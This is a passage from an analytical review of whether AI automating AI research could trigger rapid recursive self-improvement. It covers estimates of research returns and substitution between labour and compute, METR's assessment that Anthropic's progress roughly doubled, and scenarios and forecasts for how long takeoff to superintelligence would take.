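These conditions assume that a fixed number of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. But when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then grow together, so F doubles whatever the value of σ, and r again only has to exceed 1. Davidson makes a version of this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

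Better algorithms can make up for fixed hardware only if experiments on models of a given ability stay informative as the best models improve. If a laboratory has to test ideas on models nearly as large as its best one, better algorithms make experiments more efficient but also make its best model more capable, so the number of experiments it can run near that level stays the same.

Davidson thinks smaller experiments will usually be enough. He points out that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer experiments near the frontier, but algorithmic progress had not slowed. This is good evidence against σ being close to zero for such experiments. It's weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because the number of researchers also grew rapidly and could have made up for part of the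 loss.

OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. This shows that a laboratory can forecast what a known method will do at a larger scale. It is harder to tell from small tests which of many new methods will work best, and that matters more for improving software on fixed hardware.

Davidson objects to borrowing σ from the rest of the economy for several reasons. Economic studies usually cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Over longer periods, industries reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of σ rise towards 1. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times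 faster if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one.

He concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. He bases the lower limit mainly on his view, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by more than thirty times on existing chips, which nobody has been able to check. He gives a 10–40% chance of a very large software explosion, meaning a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year. He thinks a compute bottleneck is more likely to end an explosion after several orders of magnitude than to prevent it from starting.

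### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four AI laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one laboratory in one year between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of staff numbers, wages, research compute and the price of computing.

Over that time, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee. If it needs the two in a fixed proportion, the ratio should hardly change. σ measures this response as the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

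Whitfill and Wu first treated all research compute as the input and found a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its largest model, and σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

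The answers differ because each calculation became cheaper while experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive. Those models grew so much that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that human labor could not replace them.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every laboratory in every year. Because the number of experiments near the frontier is research compute divided by training compute, this meant assuming that the number never changed. They acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development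 compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. An error in the ratio would distort the estimate only if the size of the error changed over the decade.

The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies that compute does limit progress. The margin of error includes values on both sides of 1.

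Chan and colleagues reviewed this evidence a year later and called it mixed. They accept that a software explosion is probably impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments must grow that way.

### Multiplying three elasticities

Estimates of r describe what would happen once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to accelerate without more people or chips. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

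return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of software on AI ability > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues set r, the return to research, at 1 because software efficiency and the main research inputs had each been roughly tripling every year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in compute raises the score by about 15 points, and they assume that a tenfold gain in software efficiency does the same. The third elasticity is therefore about 6.5, so raising the score by one point takes about 17% more efficiency.

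They found almost no direct evidence about the remaining factor, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Each extra point would have to increase research effort by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

For comparison, they took Anthropic staff's own estimate that AI made them four times as productive, and spread the gain over the 16 points by which Opus 4.8 beats a model from February 2025, which comes to 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, well below 1. Even that is probably too high, since people may overestimate how much AI helps them and their labour is only one input to research. But the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did, which an average over 16 points doesn't show.

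The result also depends heavily on the first factor. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that software efficiency has been rising tenfold a year. If so, r is about 2.1 and the product about 1.2, and the same productivity figures would satisfy the condition.

They also suggest estimating the missing factor from the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older data imply that one extra point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. On those figures, running AI would have to account for at least half of all research spending before the loop could sustain itself. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI on internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Outsiders can't tell how close the company is to that level without knowing the starting share.

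Even if the loop passes the threshold, the acceleration may be brief. Suppose two processes each take half the computation used in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times more efficient reduces the total computation by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". AI might also become much better at problems with clear scores, including much of AI research, without becoming much better at other work. That narrow improvement would not be enough for superintelligence as most of the schemes define it.

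### More tasks and cheaper work

Standard models of research treat a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to one strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

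Software progress has to increase both the share of research tasks AI can do and the number of AI workers the chips can run. Research needs all its tasks done, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. At that value, an AI that can do half the tasks could speed up research at most about sixfold, even if running it took no computing power. At 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370-fold. But if the available chips can run only as many AI workers as there are human researchers, research effort can at most double, whatever share of the tasks the AI can do.

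A software explosion therefore requires two ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research inputs

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research inputs]

Here σ refers to substitution between tasks, not between labour and experimental compute. Research inputs are measured by the number of staff at leading laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, so the efficiency returns are 1.07.

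There is no public list of which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work lies beyond a given horizon. On that basis, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, and that the capability returns are 3.45. The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the lengths of test tasks may not be distributed like those of real research tasks.

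When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower ratio in 80% of cases, so he expects the cost of AI work to be the main obstacle. The rate of efficiency progress also contributed by far the most uncertainty. The estimates in his four sources range from 9% a year (Gundlach and colleagues) to 3.2-fold a year.

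The model leaves out experimental compute, the most disputed bottleneck. Tadepalli's upper estimate for the growth of research inputs includes experimental compute, and using that estimate lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8. The model also never reaches full automation, and it represents an AI with better research judgement than any person only as a more efficient worker, so it does not cover an explosion driven by such judgement.

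His results are compatible with those of Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate how strong the loop has been while AI did part of the research, whereas he estimates whether it would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued. A loop can be too weak to accelerate now but become strong enough as AI takes over more of the tasks.

### Experiments that could settle it

Researchers at METR ran one relevant test using a public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that people's work on the contest cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

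This suggests that the agents ran out of easy improvements and that spending more on running them would have added little. The evidence is limited because the results came from a single run on a contest that people had already worked on for a long time. The test also didn't vary labour and experimental compute separately, so it doesn't measure how well one can replace the other.

Ho and Whitfill propose measuring that by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would ideally vary the amount of labour as well. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

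Doubling the inputs may be too small a change to be informative. With equal weights on labour and compute, twice the labour makes research 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 1.47 times as fast if σ is 2.58. Managers could hardly estimate speed accurately enough to tell these apart. A hundred times the labour would make research 2 or 35 times as fast, which would be easy to tell apart. A laboratory could not hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents, if the agents can do the whole job. Trammell's proposed test with ever larger teams of agents could distinguish between such values of σ if the compute for their experiments were held constant.

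AI companies already have some of the missing information. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. These reports would improve the estimates of r and show whether running AI has become a large enough share of research spending for the loop to sustain itself.

Ho and Whitfill also want to find out how much software progress comes from better training data. If most of it does, they would think an explosion less likely. They propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, the main point of disagreement between Davidson and the sceptics. A full test would need a training run as large as those of the leading laboratories, so few organisations could carry it out.

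## How much AI has already sped up AI research

AI companies have begun to publish some of the data needed to estimate the feedback loop, and Anthropic has let outsiders examine more of it. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Other measurements range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, largely because they measure different things, and an AI that writes a program ten times as fast does not speed up a whole laboratory tenfold.

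### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

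The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Overall, METR estimated a doubling on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

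A single jump could explain the data from Anthropic's public models alone. Anthropic's trend up to early 2026 was about 13.6 points a year, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates a speed-up of 1.86 or 4.28 from such data, depending on the date chosen for the change of pace. It also suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more compute than the trend predicts, in which case the jump might be temporary.

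Scores from unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), which makes a single jump less plausible. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

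Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying the information could help other developers. But METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the unredacted version would probably not settle whether the figure is right.

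The terms of the work also gave Anthropic some influence over what METR could examine. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

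The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Applying the policy involves comparing current progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and judging whether AI is a plausible cause of the change. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed the early warning threshold in force at the time, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

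### What the laboratories count

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

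Tests of single skills show larger improvements. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the possible gain depends on how inefficient the original program is, and people choose both the goal and the way to measure success.

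Anthropic also tested whether AI could choose the next step in a research session. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, then showed models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5.

Those moments favoured the AI, because Anthropic had picked them for the researcher's mistakes. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. At these rates, Mythos Preview would make the better choice more than half the time only if over two-thirds of a researcher's decisions were mistakes of this kind.

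Anthropic measured how much research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that the share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If AI had taken over 26% of what the staff used to do and didn't help with the rest, the staff could work at most 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping with the other 74%.

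OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached this goal and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reports that researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than coding or the rate of experiments.

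Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's AI agents do three days' work for every day worked by a human researcher. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure counts how long agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours making a discovery. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) separates such measures of activity from measures of output, which include the company's own version of the Epoch index.

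### From more code to faster progress

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code would mean for research. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not sped up anything else they do. In the simplest economic model, the speed-up for a researcher is then

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other research work. If it substitutes well, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the extra code. If it substitutes poorly, they spend less time coding, which leaves more time for other work, but the speed-up per hour must be larger to explain the extra code.

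A laboratory also needs compute for experiments, which AI coding does not supply. Using a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa raises the labour speed-up to the power 0.55:

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

So an eightfold increase in code could mean research that is less than twice as fast. Useful code may also have grown less than eightfold, because AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, Kwa's more detailed model gives a researcher speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1 and an overall research speed-up of 1.4 to 1.5. Some of the extra code may do little for research, such as tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central guess for the researcher speed-up is about 2.5.

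Cotra works backwards from METR's doubled pace to estimate how much help researchers must be getting. AI improves through both better software and more training compute. If software normally supplies half of the improvement, it must advance three times as fast to double the overall pace. If it supplies two-thirds, it must advance 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better software, the labour speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times.

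Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. By this estimate, it is as if each Anthropic researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. The closeness of the two figures gives them some support, but Cotra's depends on several rough assumptions and the staff's on self-assessment.

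Other estimates of the labour speed-up needed to explain a doubling are lower. Greenblatt's formula gives 3.5, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five. The same post says it is very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful to the company in the spring as having all its staff work four times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the announcement of Mythos Preview, puts the speed-up for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at only 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

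### How fast developers feel and how fast they are

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but thought it had made them about 20% faster. When METR ran an AI agent on a small set of the tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review.

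This result is a poor guide to late 2026. The models were much weaker, and Kwa notes that part of the gap comes from inexperience with AI tools, which should not apply to Anthropic's staff. METR tried to repeat the experiment, but the results it published in February 2026 probably understate the speedup from AI, because the developers most enthusiastic about AI were likely missing and participants tended to leave out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR thinks developers stayed away mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, though its cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged some.

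In a later survey, METR tried to separate speed from value by asking both how much time AI saved and how much more valuable it made people's work. Suppose a developer uses AI to build in an hour a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand, but would never have built it without AI. The developer has finished that task ten times as fast, but the employer has gained only a chart that was not worth ten hours of work.

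In May 2026, METR criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from AI automating research was very low. The sample was too small, the possible answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. This survey came before the March poll that gave the fourfold estimate. Because Anthropic had used it to play down what AI could do, its flaws are not evidence that staff exaggerate AI's effect, but METR's warning that accurate answers are hard to get applies to both surveys.

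METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI could do all of it. By its own later estimate, such a speedup was already under way.

### The public frontier

AI progress sped up in 2024, before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

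AI coding cannot explain much of that change, at least at Anthropic, where Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code until 2025. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress without a feedback loop. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the doubling it reports at Anthropic is in addition to most of this earlier acceleration.

The evidence that the whole industry has sped up again is weaker. METR's estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, is well below its main figure for Anthropic. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that a new acceleration might have begun but it was too early to tell.

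A total's growth rate can rise even if the growth rates of its parts stay constant. In Todd's figures, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies of equal size grew at constant rates of 3.5-fold and tenfold, their combined revenue would grow 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company would make up a larger share of the total. The public frontier can also speed up simply because a faster-improving company takes the lead.

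Better tests would help, but old ones keep becoming too easy. METR says that models increasingly score near the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### A constant or a growing speed-up

One year of doubled progress isn't enough to tell whether the feedback loop has become self-sustaining, because a constant speed-up and a growing one can produce almost the same total progress at first.

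Suppose a capability index used to rise by 14 points a year. On the constant path, the pace doubles to 28 points a year in October 2025 and stays there. On the growing path, the pace starts at 1.4 times the old one, and this multiplier doubles every year.

| Date | Constant path: points gained | Growing path: points gained | Growing path: current pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 14 | 12 | 2 times |
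| October 2026 | 28 | 29 | 2.8 times |
| April 2027 | 42 | 52 | 4 times |
| October 2027 | 56 | 86 | 5.7 times |

During the first year, the paths are never much more than two points apart. That gap is too small to detect, because Epoch AI's range for a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, runs from 151.5 to 158.4, and one unusual release can move the frontier by several points, as Mythos Preview did. By April 2027 the gap is ten points, which should be detectable from several new models.

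Slower growth in the multiplier would take longer to detect. If the multiplier doubled every four years instead of every year, but still averaged two over the first year, the gap would not reach ten points until about April 2028. A laboratory that often tests its unreleased models could notice either pattern sooner than the public.

Even the constant path requires AI to help more each year, because faster progress makes new ideas harder to find sooner. Suppose software efficiency used to double every year, and research effort also had to double every year to keep up that pace. If AI then keeps research effort at twice what it would otherwise have been, the speed-up fades, with efficiency doubling about 1.6 times in the first year, 1.2 times in the second and 1.1 times in the third.

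To keep progress at twice the old pace, AI would have to multiply research effort by two at the start, by four after a year and by eight after two years. If progress at Anthropic holds steady at twice the old pace, AI's contribution to research could therefore be growing quickly. But that would not show that the loop could sustain itself, because better AI might be raising research effort by less than an accelerating loop needs, while a growing supply of chips makes up the difference. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies effective research effort by about 1.6 a year even without more labour.

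Capability scores alone cannot separate these causes, so laboratories would also have to publish how fast their research labour, experimental compute and use of AI are growing. In a note published by METR (2026), two economists who worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* think that shortages of data or compute could make an acceleration fade, but they do not find the evidence for any such limit overwhelming. METR's team at Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

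## Which assumptions lead to centuries, decades or years

Forecasts of how long takeoff would last depend mostly on the answers to four questions:

1. Is there a hardware surplus when human-level AI arrives?
2. How long does an improvement cycle take?
3. Do the returns to research hold up as AI improves?
4. Must physical industry grow before AI can become much more capable?

| Question | Years or less | Decades | Centuries |
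|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware surplus | Many thousands of copies can run at once | Many copies can run, but they have to wait for experiments | A single copy needs a noticeable share of the world's chips |
| Length of a cycle | Months, to experiment and retrain | Years, to design and make better chips | Decades, for the world economy to double |
| Returns to research | r stays above 1 | Software improvements run out early | Software and chip designs are already near their limits |
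| Physical industry | Can stay as it is | Must grow, and chips multiply faster than the economy | Must grow, and chips multiply no faster than the economy |

Better software and more hardware multiply each other's effect, so takeoff can be short if either one improves quickly. It can last centuries only if both improve slowly throughout.

### Three scenarios

Each scenario assumes that superintelligence needs a thousand times the effective compute of the first human-level system.

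**Centuries.** Suppose the extreme estimate of the brain's computing speed is right, so that all the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could run only 32 human-level systems. Suppose also that software and chip designs are close to the best possible. AI then improves only as the number of chips grows, and that number keeps pace with a world economy growing by 3% a year:

ln 1,000 / ln 1.03 ≈ 234 years

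Even a thousand times as many chips would run only 32,000 copies, too few to make the economy grow noticeably faster. The crucial assumption is that the number of chips grows slowly. Takeoff would last 72 years if the number of chips grew 10% a year, but ten years if it doubled every year.

**Decades.** Suppose that hundreds of thousands of copies can run from the start, but that they need large experiments to make progress. They improve software tenfold within a few years and then run out of ideas they can test. The remaining factor of 100 has to come from hardware. Spending on chips has levelled off, and each dollar buys 25% more computing every year, a little less than the recent 35%. In the long run the stock of computing power also grows by 25% a year:

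ln 100 / ln 1.25 ≈ 21 years

The software gains add no time because they happen while hardware is improving. This scenario depends most on the assumption that software gains stop at tenfold. If software could supply the whole thousandfold gain, with its efficiency quadrupling every four months, takeoff would last 20 months.

**Years or less.** Suppose again that there is a large surplus, but that small experiments are informative enough and r is 1.4. The stock of chips stays fixed. Each cycle takes four months, one for experiments and three for training, and the first cycle doubles the efficiency of software. During a cycle, the previous model does all the research. If doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the speed of research, Jones's equation gives

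A(new)^(1/r) = A^(1/r) + (2^(1/r) − 1) × A

where A is the efficiency at the start of the cycle. Starting from 1, efficiency rises to 2, 4.5, 12, 37, 159 and 999, so takeoff lasts six cycles, or two years. Everything depends on r. If r were 0.7, the same calculation would give about 13 years. If r were 0.5, it would give 223 years, but hardware would then overtake software as the main source of progress. With computing power growing by 25% a year, hardware alone would supply a thousandfold gain in 31 years.

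Nobody knows how much effective compute separates human-level AI from superintelligence. A higher target lengthens the scenarios very unequally.

| Scenario | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 234 years | 467 years |
| Decades | 21 years | 52 years |
| Years or less | 2 years | 3 years |

In the last scenario, the millionfold gain takes only one more year because growth is accelerating, provided software can improve that far. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could run short of data as well as compute. After 2028, new internet data will probably appear too slowly to sustain even today's pace of improvement. Models can make their own training data in programming and mathematics, but biology may need slower, more expensive tests. A data shortage would lower r, though perhaps only after several cycles of rapid progress.

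### From three years to eighteen months

In 2023 Davidson gave a roughly 50% probability that AI would go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them in less than three years. He gave an 80% probability that this would take less than ten years and a 10% probability that it would take less than about four months.

His calculation started from a guess that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. He had little evidence for that number and considered anything from ten to a hundred million plausible. The estimate of the duration then changed as he added detail:

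- With human investment alone, effective compute would grow about 3.2-fold a year, so the gap would take eight years to cross.
- A more careful model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, raised this to 12 years.
- Letting AI do part of the research and other work cut it to five.
- Allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs brought the median down to about three.

The feedback from AI to research more than halved the duration. Davidson expected the next stage, from human-level AI to superintelligence, to take less than a year. He reasoned that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year and that human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

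Forecasters can now start from measurements of how much AI speeds up research, which did not exist in 2023. The AI Futures Project estimates that the passage from an Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI would take 18 months at full speed. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model around this figure. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, capability F rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI:

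dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √(research compute)

Research is thus ten times as productive at the end as at the beginning with the same compute. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Gan chose θ to make takeoff last 18 months, so the model is no independent evidence for that length. It is useful for seeing what the estimate depends on. Removing the feedback, the growth in compute, or both from the equation gives these durations:

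| Better AI speeds up research | Compute keeps growing | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 18 months |
| No | Yes | 30 months |
| Yes | No | 32 months |
| No | No | 81 months |

On existing hardware, the 18-month takeoff would therefore last almost three years. Most of the visible change would come late. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), capability takes about 15 months to get halfway when compute is growing, and only three more to cover the rest. The paper also considers a 36-month takeoff.

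The AI Futures Project's forecasters disagree about how to adjust their model. In August 2026 they began simulating the training run needed to put each software improvement into use, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Eli Lifland then shortened his forecast because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

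In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. He thought takeoffs of more than five years would be quite unlikely once automated hardware research was taken into account. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum length of six months, to allow for delays that nobody had thought of. These limits are rough guesses, but they show that even someone who expects a short takeoff worries about the length of the cycle.

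### Forecasts after METR's report

In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, and many forecasts changed within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

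All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company that reached this milestone would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had a median of November 2027 for a much easier milestone, the Automated Coder. Lifland's median for it was January 2030.

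Lifland and colleagues checked the new forecast with several simple extrapolations. Those based on research judgement, the share of Anthropic's work that AI does, and staff estimates of how much AI helps all put a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data from one company over a short period. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast was later.

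These arrival dates are only indirect evidence of how long takeoff would last. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in mid-2027 and top-expert-dominating AI by the end of that year, that part of takeoff would last six months, and reaching superintelligence would take longer.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He notes that a small change in how quickly progress accelerates can move the date a great deal. He also thinks many people should have changed their minds months earlier and that some are now overreacting.

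Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, speaking for himself, that there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed development. That year includes the time before takeoff starts, so in those cases takeoff itself would last less than a year. Christiano defines slow takeoff by the growth of world output. If output then doubled within another year, takeoff would be fast by his definition, because no four-year doubling would have come first. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that Christiano considers the timing highly uncertain.

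A takeoff could also last much longer if governments chose to slow it. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They hold AI at the level of top human experts for the last five of those years. None of the four questions covers this possibility.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

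Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, expected superintelligence to take most of a decade until he changed his mind in the autumn of 2026, for reasons he gives in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027. He calls this superintelligence, although it need only match the best humans.

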